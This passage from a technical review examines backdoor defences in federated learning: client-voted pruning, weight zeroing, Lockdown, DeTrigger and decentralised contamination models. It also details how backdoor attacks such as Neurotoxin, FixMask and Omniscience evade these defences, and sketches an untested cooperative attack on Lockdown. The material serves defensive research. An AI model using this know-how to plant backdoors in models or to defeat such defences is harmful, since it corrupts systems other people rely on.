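Because pruning alone often failed, Wu and colleagues added a step that removes unusually large weights. They reason that most of the neurons left after pruning raise the score for the correct label. If only a few raise the score for the attacker's label, those few must have a very large effect to change the prediction. Suppose ten neurons each add 1 to the score for "9", and two backdoor neurons raise the score for "0". For the network to output "0", the two must add an average of more than 5 each, which probably requires some extreme weights.

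The server calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of all the weights in the last convolutional layer, and sets to zero every weight outside the range

$$\mu-\Delta\sigma\;\le\; w\;\le\;\mu+\Delta\sigma$$

It starts with a large $\Delta$ to remove only the most extreme weights, then lowers $\Delta$ until accuracy falls below a limit. The paper calls this "adjusting" weights, but it amounts to pruning individual weights. It also normalises the network's inputs so that an attacker can't get the same effect from extreme input values.

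This step needs no information from the clients unless the server has to ask them about accuracy. On a small MNIST network, with 8 and 16 neurons in its two convolutional layers, it alone reduced the average attack success rate from over 99% to 3.2%. On a network with 20 and 50 neurons, the average was still 42.5%, and individual results ranged from 0.3% to 99.2%. Wu and colleagues suggest that a backdoor in the larger network can spread over many redundant neurons and so doesn't need extreme weights. They therefore combine the two steps, pruning first to remove many of those neurons.

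After pruning and before zeroing, the server and clients can fine-tune the model by federated averaging until accuracy stops improving, usually for about ten rounds. Attackers also take part in this fine-tuning and can put the backdoor back, so the server zeroes the extreme weights last.

On MNIST, pruning and zeroing together reduced the average attack success rate from 99.7% to 8.4%, but reduced clean accuracy from 98.3% to 94.4%. With fine-tuning between the two steps, the attack success rate was 4.7% and clean accuracy was 96.9%. The worst case was the backdoor that turned 3s into 9s, which still worked 26.3% of the time.

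The Fashion-MNIST tests, on small greyscale images of clothing, used a one-pixel trigger and ten clients, one of them malicious. The CIFAR-10 tests also had ten clients, but four were malicious and used the Distributed Backdoor Attack, in which each trains on a different piece of the trigger. Each client again had data from only three classes. The table gives averages over nine target classes.

| Stage | Fashion-MNIST, clean accuracy | Fashion-MNIST, attack success | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, attack success |
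|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training | 88.1% | 99.7% | 72.4% | 87.6% |
| Pruning only | 82.8% | 23.6% | 71.9% | 46.6% |
| Pruning, then zeroing weights | 82.5% | 1.9% | 71.1% | 13.0% |
| Pruning, fine-tuning, then zeroing weights | 86.4% | 6.4% | 71.5% | 32.7% |

Fine-tuning was useful on Fashion-MNIST, where it restored almost four points of accuracy but raised the attack success rate by 4.5 points. On CIFAR-10, it gained only 0.4 points of accuracy and raised the attack success rate by almost 20 points. The backdoor that made the model label trucks as deer succeeded 3.3% of the time after pruning alone and 49.1% after fine-tuning and zeroing. This looks like the relearning that Min and colleagues found, with attackers supplying the poisoned training themselves. A server facing several attackers would have done better to skip fine-tuning on CIFAR-10.

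Another experiment on MNIST used 50 clients, five of them malicious. Wu and colleagues varied the number of clients the server picked in each training round from 5 to 25, which made little difference to the defence. Their graph shows accuracy and attack success while the server zeroes weights, the step that depends least on the clients. The proportion of attackers stayed at 10% throughout. The experiment therefore supports using the method when only some clients train in each round, but gives little evidence of how well voting works with more attackers.

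### How far dishonest clients can bias the result

The formula for the mean rank shows how much influence a dishonest client has. Suppose a client would honestly give the backdoor neuron rank $r$ but gives it rank $P$ to protect it. The mean rises by $(P-r)/N$. This is greatest when $r$ is 1, so $m$ dishonest clients can raise a neuron's mean rank by at most

$$\frac{m\,(P-1)}{N}$$

If ten clients rank 50 neurons, one dishonest client can move a neuron's mean rank by at most 49/10 = 4.9 places, and four can move it by at most 19.6.

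If $f=m/N$ is the malicious share of the clients, the limit is $f(P-1)$, which for a given $f$ does not depend on the number of clients. Five malicious clients among 50, or 100 among 1,000, can also move the mean by 4.9 places, while one among 1,000 can move it by only 0.049. Adding honest clients therefore makes the ranking safer, but adding clients does not help if the same proportion of them are malicious. If anyone can join, one attacker may be able to increase the malicious share by registering many clients.

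A neuron's place in the pruning order can change by more than its mean rank, because liars can also lower the mean ranks of other neurons. Suppose the honest clients all rank 50 neurons in the same order, with the backdoor neuron 10th. If four of the ten clients are liars and put it last, its mean rank is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 50 = 26. The liars then give rank 1 to the neuron that honest clients place 42nd, rank 2 to the one they place 41st, and so on. The 42nd neuron's mean rank becomes 0.6 × 42 + 0.4 × 1 = 25.6, just below 26, and the others' are lower still. This moves the backdoor neuron to 42nd in the pruning order. In the experiment with 18 label pairs, the server removed between 30 and 40 of the 50 neurons, so a neuron in 42nd place would have survived. One liar using the same trick could move the backdoor neuron only from 10th to 15th, and the server would still remove it.

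When honest clients disagree, the mean ranks are closer together, so a dishonest client can change the ranking more easily. If nine honest clients ranked 50 neurons at random, the mean ranks would have a standard deviation of about 4.8 places, so a shift of 4.9 could move a neuron past many others. Real clients agree more than that, but non-IID data make them disagree about which neurons are useful.

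Wu and colleagues recommend votes partly because a false ranking can shift a neuron by more places in a larger layer, but the ranking scale is also longer there. As a share of that scale, dishonest clients can move a neuron's mean rank by at most $f$, which is also the most they can move $V_k$. Voting does help when honest clients agree. If they all want to prune a neuron, at most a share $f$ of the votes will be to keep it.

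Voting helps less when clients hold data from different classes. If ten clients hold three digits each, an average of three clients have any given digit. A neuron that matters only for 7s might then get three votes to keep it, a share of 0.3. If no honest client uses the backdoor neuron, only attackers vote to keep it. With one attacker, its share is 0.1 and the server prunes it first. With four attackers, its share is 0.4 and the server prunes the neuron for 7s first. This might reduce accuracy enough to stop the pruning before it reaches the backdoor neuron.

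The experiments are mostly consistent with this. Wu and colleagues tested attackers who ranked backdoor neurons as important, and others who trained the backdoor to avoid neurons that the server was likely to prune. With 10% of clients malicious, they report that these attacks had almost no effect on the defence. In the 2022 version, they varied the number of attackers among ten clients. As that number rose, the attackers' rankings protected the backdoor neurons and pruning stopped working. The full method still removed most backdoors when more than half the clients were malicious, because zeroing extreme weights doesn't depend on the clients' votes. That test used only MNIST, on which weight zeroing works well.

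An attacker can also avoid extreme weights during training. Wu and colleagues found that pruning greatly weakened such attacks, because the backdoor then had to rely on dormant neurons. Neither version of the paper describes an attacker who avoids both extreme weights and dormant neurons.

In principle, votes can be counted without a server, although someone must still decide when to stop pruning. If every participant's vote counted equally, a given share of malicious participants would bias the result as much as it would with a server.

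### The 2022 revision and later tests

The revised paper keeps the method and most of the results. Besides the test with more attackers, it adds timings, which show that pruning takes about the same time whatever the model or dataset, because it needs only one round of communication. It also compares the method with Neural Cleanse, a defence that tries to reconstruct the trigger and then uses it to repair the network. Wu and colleagues let Neural Cleanse use the test images and chose its settings to give the lowest attack success rate.

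| Dataset | Neural Cleanse, clean accuracy | Neural Cleanse, attack success | Full voting method, clean accuracy | Full voting method, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.0% | 3.8% | 96.9% | 4.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.8% | 94.7% | 86.4% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.7% | 47.9% | 71.5% | 32.7% |

The federated method was clearly better on Fashion-MNIST and moderately better on CIFAR-10. The paper does not compare it with fine-pruning by a server that has clean images, so it does not show how much the method loses by relying on clients' votes.

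Two inconsistencies in the paper call for caution. The 2020 and 2022 versions report identical CIFAR-10 results, but the first describes a network with four convolutional layers and the second calls it VGG11, a standard network with eight. Both versions also say the method reduces average attack success to below 2% on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The tables support this for Fashion-MNIST, but the lowest average for the combined steps on MNIST is 4.7%.

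*On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (Fang and Chen, 2023) is the nearest thing to an independent retest. It used 20 clients, four of them malicious, with non-IID data. Even without an attack, the defence reduced accuracy from 71.7% to 63.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 37.8% to 32.1% on Tiny ImageNet. All three kinds of backdoor tested on CIFAR-10 survived it. The accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 is much larger than Wu and colleagues report, but Fang and Chen zeroed extreme weights every few rounds during training instead of once at the end. They also write that clients give the least active neuron the lowest rank and that the server prunes neurons with *larger* average ranks. If their code did the same, it removed the most active neurons, which would explain some of the damage.

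*Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023), co-written by two of the people who proposed the method, later tested it with 100 clients. Pruning weakened a standard backdoor but failed against attackers who had planned for it, even though only five clients were malicious and all 100 had similar data.

Ding, Yang and Huang (2024) tested pruning without client votes in *FLAIN*. The server used its own clean images, 20 per class for the simpler datasets and 60 for CIFAR-10, to identify and prune low-activation inputs to the first fully connected layer. Four of the ten clients were malicious, and all ten had similar data. On Fashion-MNIST, the attack success rate after pruning was 0.2% when the attackers' target was class 5, 54.4% for class 6 and 3.8% for class 7. On CIFAR-10, it was 84.1%, 14.5% and 65.3% for the same targets. The results varied widely with the target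 label even without voting, so dishonest or poorly informed voters can't be the only reason for the variation.

Pruning did worse when Ding and colleagues split the data unevenly and switched to the Distributed Backdoor Attack. The attack's success rate then ranged from 56% to 77% on Fashion-MNIST and from 79% to 92% on CIFAR-10. Because they changed both at once, the figures don't show how much each change contributed.

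Their own method selects connections in the same way, but instead of setting the weights to zero, it flips the sign of the change that training made to them, so a weight that went from 0.1 to 0.5 would become −0.3. This kept attack success at or below 3.6% in all these tests, but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to five points. Low activation therefore still helped locate the backdoor, even when deleting the weights did not remove it. The method, however, needs a server with clean images, which Wu and colleagues were trying to do without.

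*SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) argues that client voting can remove useful neurons and miss backdoors spread over many neurons. It uses the term "neuron entanglement" for cases where the same neurons serve both the backdoor and ordinary classification, and proposes retraining the model to forget the trigger without deleting any neurons.

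## Why federated averaging hides backdoor weights

A server could prune without clients' votes by using channel Lipschitzness pruning, which uses only the size of the weights. *Lockdown* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a federated network and found that it worked much worse than on a centrally trained one. The paper calls the cause poison-coupling. After federated averaging, backdoor weights are statistically similar to ordinary weights, so outlier detection can't identify them.

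### The evidence for poison-coupling

Huang and colleagues compared two copies of ResNet-9, a small image network, both trained on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets backdoor. One was trained centrally and the other by federated averaging. In the federated copy, the attack success rate fell to about 30% only after heavy pruning, which also lowered clean accuracy by about 35%. The federated network's pruning scores for the last convolutional layer lay in a narrower range than the central network's, as did the overall sizes of its channels' weights.

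A hypothetical layer shows why a narrow range matters. Suppose 100 channels have scores that average 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the backdoor adds 1.0 in total. If one channel receives the whole increase, it scores 2.0. The layer's mean becomes 1.01 and its standard deviation 0.14, so a cutoff three standard deviations above the mean is 1.43, and the defender prunes the right channel. If ten channels share the increase, they score about 1.1 each. The cutoff is then 1.32, and the defender will probably prune none of them. Lowering the cutoff to 1.1 would remove about half of the ten, along with about 14 of the 90 ordinary channels.

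The experiment covers one architecture, one dataset, one attack and one pruning method. The 30% attack success rate that remained after pruning is weak evidence that averaging hides backdoor weights, because BadNets still had a 33% success rate when Iwahana and colleagues retested the same pruning method on centrally trained networks. The narrower range of scores is more direct evidence, but it comes from a single pair of networks.

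Poison-coupling is also a narrower claim than saying that the backdoor and ordinary classification use the same neurons. *FAROS* (2026), which proposes another federated defence, says that pruning assumes the two tasks activate different neurons. That assumption could hold even when all the neurons have weights of similar size. A defender might then be able to find backdoor neurons by measuring activations but not by comparing weight sizes, which would fit the partial success of client voting in the previous section.

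### What averaging could have to do with it

Averaging by itself can't be the whole explanation. Suppose $M$ clients with equal amounts of data each take one gradient step on their own loss $f_i$, and the server averages the results:

$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(w-\eta\nabla f_i(w)\big)=w-\eta\nabla\Big(\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}f_i(w)\Big)$$

The right side is the step a central trainer would take on everyone's combined data, so both methods would produce the same network and the same backdoor weights. Any difference must come from something else, most obviously the many steps clients take between averages. In the main experiments of Huang and colleagues, each of 40 clients makes two passes through its data in every round, which is about 40 steps when CIFAR-10 is split evenly.

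During those steps, each attacker's model can move in its own direction. One attacker might strengthen the trigger through channel 12 and another through channel 47, and their choices might change from round to round. The average would contain a little of each, much like the ten channels above. Honest clients also keep adjusting the same weights. In *FedUP*, Romandini, Borcea and colleagues (2025) measured which weights in a deep layer each client influenced during one round, and found considerable overlap between clients.

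This explanation is plausible, but Huang and colleagues did not test it. A good test would train both networks on the same poisoned images for the same number of passes, and vary only the number of local steps between averages. The explanation would be supported if scores became more alike as the number of local steps rose. Measuring each channel's response to the real trigger would also show whether the backdoor had spread over more channels or no longer depended on large weights.

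### Pruning federated graph classifiers

Some evidence from outside image classification suggests that pruning a federated network can fail badly. *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that classify graphs, such as molecules or records of online discussions. The trigger is a small group of connected points, and a trained generator chooses its position and shape for each graph.

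The table gives results for pruning 20% of a network attacked by four malicious clients, using the version of the attack that also adapts the trigger's size. The third column gives the accuracy of a classifier that always predicts the most common class, calculated from the numbers of test graphs.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, before → after | Always the most common class | Attack success, before → after |
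|---|---|---|---|
| BITCOIN | 72% → 57% | 50% | 90% → 73% |
| MUTAG | 73% → 33% | 67% | 85% → 0% |
| PROTEINS | 72% → 58% | 59% | 81% → 54% |
| DD | 72% → 52% | 52% | 74% → 62% |
| COLLAB | 72% → 57% | 48% | 80% → 65% |
| RDT-M5K | 52% → 34% | 32% | 84% → 67% |

On MUTAG, the attack stopped working after pruning, but accuracy was only 33%. The test set has 42 graphs in one class and 21 in the other, so a network that assigns every graph to the smaller class would get exactly that score. The attack presumably failed because the network could no longer tell the classes apart. On PROTEINS and DD, the pruned networks were no more accurate than always predicting the most common class, yet the attack still worked more than half the time. Pruning only 10% did less damage, but lowered the attack success rate by at most nine points.

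These results are consistent with poison-coupling, but they don't show that averaging was responsible. Yang and colleagues did not prune a centrally trained network for comparison, and a trigger fitted to the important parts of each graph might be hard to prune even without averaging.

### Lockdown

Huang and colleagues responded with Lockdown, which changes how the network is trained. Each client trains only some of the weights and gradually changes its selection to suit its own data. The idea is that attackers will select weights that are useful for the backdoor, while honest clients mostly won't. At the end, the server keeps only the weights that enough clients have selected.

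In round $t$, client $i$ trains the weights marked with a one in its mask $m_{i,t}$. All clients start with the same random mask, which by default keeps a quarter of the weights and removes a larger share of the weights in large layers than in small ones. Each round has five steps.

1. The server sends client $i$ the selected part of the global model, $w_{i,t,0}=m_{i,t}\odot w_t$.

2. The client adds some weights to its mask. It computes the gradient of its loss for all the weights, including those outside the mask, and adds the ones with the largest gradients:
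$$m_{i,t+\frac12}=m_{i,t}+\mathrm{Top}_{\alpha_{t-1}}\big(|\nabla f_i(w_{i,t,0})|\big)$$
Here $\alpha$ is the share of each layer's weights to exchange. The client skips this step in the first round, since it hasn't dropped any weights yet.

3. The client trains for $K$ steps and changes only the weights in its mask:
$$w_{i,t,k+1}=w_{i,t,k}-\eta\, m_{i,t+\frac12}\odot\nabla f_i(w_{i,t,k})$$

4. It drops the smallest weights from the mask and sends the new mask and its trained weights to the server:
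$$m_{i,t+1}=m_{i,t+\frac12}-\mathrm{Bottom}_{\alpha_t}\big(|w_{i,t,K}|\big)$$

5. The server averages the changes:
$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M} m_{i,t+1}\odot(w_t-w_{i,t,K})$$

After the last round $T$, the server counts how many clients have each weight $j$ in their masks. It keeps the weight if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M}[m_{i,T}]_j\ge\theta$$

and otherwise sets it to zero. With 40 clients, the default quorum $\theta$ is 20.

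In a simple example, five clients, one of them an attacker, train a network with six weights. At the end of training, each client has three weights in its mask.

| Client | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacker | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
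| Total | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With a quorum of three, the server keeps A, B and C. During training, the attacker could still change the global values of E and F. If the attacker raised F from 0.10 to 0.60, averaging raised its global value to 0.10 + 0.50/5 = 0.20. But no honest client trained F, and the server now deletes it.

The server also deletes D, which two honest clients were using, perhaps because only they had pictures of trucks. A quorum of two would keep D and still remove E and F, but a second attacker who selected E and F could then save them. The best quorum depends on the number of attackers, which the server doesn't know. Huang and colleagues recommend a quorum of half the clients.

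The count does not protect against a backdoor in A, which every client uses. Lockdown therefore depends on attackers choosing different weights from honest clients.

Clients exchange few of the weights in their masks. $\alpha_t$ starts at 0.0001 and falls to zero along a cosine curve, so over 200 rounds its values add up to about 0.01. For a ResNet-9 with 6.57 million weights, each client makes at most about 66,000 exchanges, or 4% of the 1.64 million weights it trains at any one time, so most of the original shared mask must survive.

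### How well Lockdown works

The standard experiment had 40 clients, including four attackers who each poisoned half their data with the BadNets trigger. Huang and colleagues compared Lockdown with plain federated averaging and four robust aggregation methods. RLR reverses the change to a weight when too few clients agree on its direction. Krum uses the single update closest to its neighbours. RFA takes a geometric median of the updates, and trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values for each weight before averaging. The non-IID columns use a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5.

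| Method on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, IID | Attack success, IID | Clean accuracy, non-IID | Attack success, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 91.0% | 66.1% | 88.8% | 86.4% |
| RLR | 86.3% | 4.3% | 72.9% | 29.5% |
| Krum | 76.4% | 4.3% | 43.4% | 11.1% |
| RFA | 90.8% | 83.7% | 88.3% | 90.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 90.9% | 61.7% | 88.3% | 84.6% |
| Lockdown | 90.1% | 7.1% | 86.1% | 3.4% |

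Lockdown was the only method that stopped the attack in both settings without a large loss of accuracy, though the loss grew as the data became more uneven. Compared with plain averaging, it lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points with IID data, 2.7 points at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5 and 3.7 points at 0.2. As with D in the example, clients with different data agree on fewer weights, so the server deletes more of the useful ones.

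Small differences between these figures mean little. Lockdown with no weights masked is the same as federated averaging, and Huang and colleagues report attack success rates of 70.3% and 86.4% for it in two non-IID experiments. The gap between Lockdown and federated averaging is much larger than this 16-point difference.

With non-IID data, attacks against Lockdown succeeded most often when attackers poisoned the smallest share of their data. The success rate was 7.6% when they poisoned 5% and 3.3% when they poisoned 80%. Huang and colleagues argue that attackers with less poisoned data choose masks more like those of honest clients. But their attack is also weaker, succeeding only 17.3% of the time under plain averaging.

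When 40% of the clients were attackers, Lockdown still lowered the attack success rate by at least 30 points compared with federated averaging, while reducing accuracy by no more than five points. Krum gave no protection at that level, and RLR gave very little. But an attack that succeeded 90% of the time without a defence would still succeed 60% of the time after a 30-point reduction.

Lockdown's results on other datasets were mixed. The attack success rate was at most 2.5% on CIFAR-100. On Fashion-MNIST it was 4.4% with IID data but 15.6% with non-IID data. On Tiny ImageNet it was about 3%, but the network's clean accuracy was below 10% with Lockdown and only about 12% with plain averaging, so this result is weak evidence of how Lockdown would affect a network that had learned the task properly.

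#### Attacks designed for Lockdown

The next table gives the success rates of different attacks against Lockdown on CIFAR-10. The sinusoidal attack adds a faint wave pattern to the whole image. Neurotoxin trains the backdoor into weights that honest clients rarely change, so that it lasts longer after the attackers leave. Huang and colleagues designed FixMask and Omniscience to defeat their own method.

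| Attack | IID | Non-IID |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 7.1% | 3.4% |
| Distributed Backdoor Attack | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Sinusoidal | 4.6% | 2.0% |
| Neurotoxin | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| FixMask | 63.5% | 86.3% |
| FixMask, with faster exchange of weights | 3.5% | 4.6% |
| Omniscience | 44.7% | 86.3% |

Neurotoxin is a poor choice against Lockdown because it puts the backdoor in weights that honest clients don't use, and the server deletes those weights. A scaling attack also failed, but only after Huang and colleagues capped the size of updates, which left it with a success rate of 3.2%.

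In FixMask, attackers never change their masks. They train the backdoor into the weights selected by the original shared mask, most of which honest clients also keep. If honest clients replace at most 4% of their weights, nearly everything in the original mask should reach the quorum.

Huang and colleagues stopped FixMask by raising the initial $\alpha$ from 0.0001 to 0.1, which lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points with IID data and 1.1 points with non-IID data. Honest clients' masks then move away from the original, and attackers who keep it are outvoted. Also giving clients different starting masks worked about as well.

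In the Omniscience attack, the attackers are assumed to know which weights will survive the final count, and they train the backdoor into those. Lockdown does not defend against it. Huang and colleagues consider the attack difficult because each client receives only its own part of the model, but this may be less of an obstacle if attackers cooperate. Four attackers with a quarter of the weights each could, in principle, choose masks that together cover the whole model, then look for weights whose changes suggest that many clients train them. Huang and colleagues don't test such an attack.

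The non-IID results for Omniscience match those for FixMask in every column, and the results for the scaling attack are identical for IID and non-IID data. These may be copying errors, so the figures may be unreliable.

#### Which parts of Lockdown matter

Training a smaller network is not enough to stop the backdoor. When clients kept the original mask throughout training, the attack success rate was 49.4% with IID data and 85.3% with non-IID data. Setting the initial $\alpha$ to 0.00001 lowered these rates to 5.2% and 8.5%. At that setting, a client exchanges at most about 6,600 weights over all of training, or 0.4% of those it trains at any one time.

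So, at least for this attack, a very small difference between masks can determine whether the backdoor survives. This suggests that when attackers can select their own weights, the backdoor comes to depend on a few of them. In one network, Huang and colleagues traced the backdoor to a single filter that stood out in an attacker's mask and contributed strongly to "horse", the attacker's target class.

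The way clients choose new weights also affects the attack success rate. When they used gradients, the rate was 1.4% for IID data and 2.2% for non-IID data, compared with 13.0% and 17.2% when they chose at random. However, random choice gave better accuracy with non-IID data, at 88.9% compared with 84.9%. Clients with different data choose different weights when they use gradients, which separates honest clients from one another as well as from attackers.

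Lockdown reduces the data that clients and server exchange to a quarter, from 2.10 to 0.525 gigabytes per round for all 40 clients. It doesn't necessarily make training faster, because current hardware speeds up sparse networks only when the zeros follow a regular pattern. It also has to run during training, so it can't repair an already trained federated network. Huang and colleagues leave training without a server to future work.

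### Pruning before the server averages

Another way to avoid poison-coupling is to check each client's model for the backdoor before averaging. This requires the server to see individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents.

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *DeTrigger*, describe a method that estimates a trigger from each update and prunes the weights that respond to it. The server needs a few clean images covering every class. For each client's model and each possible target class, it does the following:

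1. It calculates how changing each pixel of a clean image would push the model towards the target class. It first divides the model's class scores by five, which makes the model less certain and reduces the influence of the particular image.
2. It keeps only the changes that favour the target class, averages them over the clean images, and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1.
3. It keeps the pixels with values above 0.5, pastes this pattern onto the images, and repeats the calculation to refine it.

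With ten classes and 50 clients, this gives 500 candidate triggers. A gradient search will find some pattern that fools even a clean model, so the server has to decide which candidates are real. It computes the total variation of each pattern $x$:

$$TV(x)=\sum_{i,j}\big(|x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j}|+|x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j}|\big)$$

Compact patterns have low total variation. Four bright pixels away from the image's edge have a total variation of 8 if they form a square block and 16 if they are isolated. Real triggers are often compact patches, so the server treats a model as suspicious if its estimated trigger has low total variation. It then pastes that trigger onto clean images and checks whether the model's predictions change to the target class. If they do, it tests the remaining models with the same trigger, which can expose attackers that the first check missed.

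The server could discard the malicious models, but it would also lose anything useful they had learned. Lee and colleagues showed this with ten MNIST clients. Five were attackers, and they held the examples of 7, 8 and 9 that the honest clients lacked. Excluding the attackers reduced the attack success rate from 50% to 2%, but the network became much worse at recognising those three digits.

DeTrigger feeds images with the estimated trigger into each malicious model, ranks the weights by the size of their gradients, and sets the highest-ranked ones to zero. The server then averages the pruned models with the others.

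The main tests of DeTrigger used 100 clients, 25 of them attackers, with non-IID data. On CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs, the final network was more accurate on clean images than one trained without the attackers' models, which supports pruning those models instead of discarding them. The largest reduction in attack success was 98.9%, for a two-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-100. DeTrigger blocked about 60% of attacks with one clean image, and clearly more with ten.

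DeTrigger took about 0.71 seconds per round with 50 clients. Neural Cleanse took 251 times as long. Taking the median of the updates was more than four times faster than DeTrigger but protected less well in these tests.

All the tests used visible patches, usually a 4 × 4 pixel red square on CIFAR images. Lee and colleagues tried eight colours, positions and shapes, and the method still worked when it reconstructed the trigger imperfectly. But they did not test triggers spread over the whole image, such as Blended or WaNet, and the total variation check looks for the opposite kind of pattern. They acknowledge that an attacker could choose a trigger with high total variation and suggest adjusting the threshold, but did not test that either.

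#### Pruning after someone has identified the attackers

The method that Romandini and colleagues propose starts with more information. It assumes that another defence has already identified the malicious clients, and aims to remove what they taught the global model in earlier rounds. The server averages the latest honest models to get $w^B$ and the latest malicious ones to get $w^M$. It then scores each weight by

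$$r_j=(w^M_j-w^B_j)^2\,|w_j|$$

where $w_j$ is the weight's value in the previous global model. The paper's pseudocode leaves out the absolute value, but its description says that the method selects weights of large magnitude.

If a weight is 0.5 in the honest average, 0.9 in the malicious average and 0.6 in the previous global model, it scores (0.9 − 0.5)² × 0.6 = 0.096. A weight with the same difference between the two averages but a previous value of 0.05 scores only 0.008. In each convolutional or fully connected layer, the server sets the highest-scoring weights to zero in the honest average. The remaining clients then train for a few more rounds, during which these weights can become non-zero again.

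In the backdoor tests on CIFAR-10, 30% to 45% of the clients were malicious. Before pruning, the global model gave the attackers' labels to 73% to 93% of the poisoned data. After pruning, it did so for 2% to 5%, about the same as a network retrained from scratch without the attackers. Clean accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. Recovery took one to three rounds, compared with 23 to 56 for retraining.

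These results are the strongest among the newer pruning methods described here, but this method also has the easiest task. The attackers have already been identified and excluded, so they can't put the backdoor back during recovery. The results also use the best pruning percentage for each setting, which was 10% to 12% for IID data and 3% to 5% for non-IID data. When honest clients hold different data, their updates overlap more with the attackers' updates, so heavier pruning would remove more of what the honest clients had learned.

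Romandini and colleagues give a formula for choosing the percentage of weights to prune without trying several. They measure how similar the clients' last layers are, convert the similarity to a number $z$ between 0 and 1, and prune a share $0.14z^5+0.01$ of the weights. For their non-IID data, $z$ is 0.78 and the formula gives 5%. For their IID data, $z$ is 0.98 and the formula gives almost 14%, although the paper states about 10%. The method tolerates small errors in the percentage because a few extra training rounds can restore useful knowledge or overwrite what remains of the backdoor.

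*FedSurrogate* (2026) proposes replacing whole layers instead of deleting weights. The server looks for layers where clients' updates point in unusually different directions, and uses them to identify malicious clients. It then replaces those layers in each malicious update with the same layers from a similar honest client, and keeps the rest of the update. Like DeTrigger, FedSurrogate tries to preserve what attackers have learned about the ordinary task, but it doesn't require the server to have clean images.

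## How a backdoor spreads between nodes without a server

When a server averages a malicious update into the global model, every client receives the backdoor in the next round. In decentralised federated learning, an attacker can send its model only to its neighbours. The neighbours absorb part of the backdoor when they average that model with their own, and they pass some of it on to their own neighbours in the next round. The backdoor therefore travels at most one link per round. It weakens as it spreads because each node averages it with models that contain less of it, and training on clean data weakens it further. The attacker, however, sends out a new copy every round.

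In a simple example, four nodes are connected in a line, A–B–C–D, and A is the attacker. Each model has a contamination level, which is 0 for a clean model and always 1 for A's. In each round, an honest node's new level is the equally weighted average of its own level and its neighbours' levels, reduced by 10% to account for honest training. After one round, B's level is 0.9 × (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.30.

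| Round | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Long run | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.32 |

If honest training removes only 1% of the backdoor per round, the long-run levels are 0.93, 0.88 and 0.87. Distance from the attacker always delays the backdoor, but it gives much lasting protection only if the backdoor fades quickly.

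### The linear model

Pan and Tang (2026), in *Beyond Passive Aggregation*, describe this process for any network, by analogy with models of epidemics. The vector $s(t)$ holds every node's contamination level in round $t$, and changes according to

$$s(t+1) = (I-\Lambda)\,W\,s(t) + u$$

$W$ is the table of mixing proportions introduced earlier. $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix whose entry $\lambda_i$ is the share of contamination that honest node $i$ loses per round, with zeros for attackers. The vector $u$ lists the amount of contamination each attacker adds per round, with zeros for honest nodes.

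Write $A$ for $(I-\Lambda)W$. Pan and Tang prove that the levels settle down if contamination can travel between any two nodes and at least one honest node loses some of it. The steady state is

$$s^* = (I-A)^{-1}u = u + Au + A^2u + \dots$$

The term $A^k u$ is the contamination attackers added $k$ rounds ago, after $k$ rounds of mixing and fading. Every route through the network contributes, including indirect ones. The example above fixes the attacker's level at 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. In the full model, the attacker's level depends on what it adds and what it takes from its neighbours, so levels can be far above 1.

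Pan and Tang also give an upper limit on the contamination of an honest node $i$ that is $d_{is}$ links away from a single attacker $s$:

$$s_i(t) \le u_s\,(1-\lambda)^{d_{is}}\sum_{k=0}^{t-d_{is}}(1-\lambda)^k$$

The factor before the sum accounts for fading at each link, and the sum accounts for build-up over time. The sum has no terms until $t$ reaches $d_{is}$ because the backdoor needs that many rounds to arrive. With $u_s = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the limit eventually reaches 9 for a direct neighbour and 5.9 for a node five links away. The limit falls slowly with distance because the proof replaces all the mixing proportions with 1, which ignores dilution.

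The proof also applies the honest nodes' loss rate to the attacker, which has no such loss in the model, so the limit can fail. Suppose an attacker with $u_s = 1$ gives 90% of the weight to its own model and 10% to its only neighbour's, while the neighbour weights the two models equally. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the neighbour's steady level is 45, five times the supposed maximum. Attackers have good reason to ignore their neighbours, since averaging would dilute the backdoor, and Pan and Tang assume elsewhere that they do. The error doesn't affect the equation for $s(t+1)$.

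That equation is a simplification. It represents a backdoor as one number per node, and it assumes that attackers add the same amount every round and that honest training removes a fixed share. Pan and Tang acknowledge that a backdoor fades in a more complicated way in a real network, and say they chose a linear form to make the mathematics manageable.

They tested the equation on 20 nodes, with $\lambda$ set to 0.3, by comparing its ranking of the nodes with a ranking by measured attack success rate. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.49 for a language model that classified sentences from medical abstracts and 0.68 for a small network that classified traffic signs. If there were no ties, the equation put about 75% and 84% of pairs of nodes in the right order, respectively.

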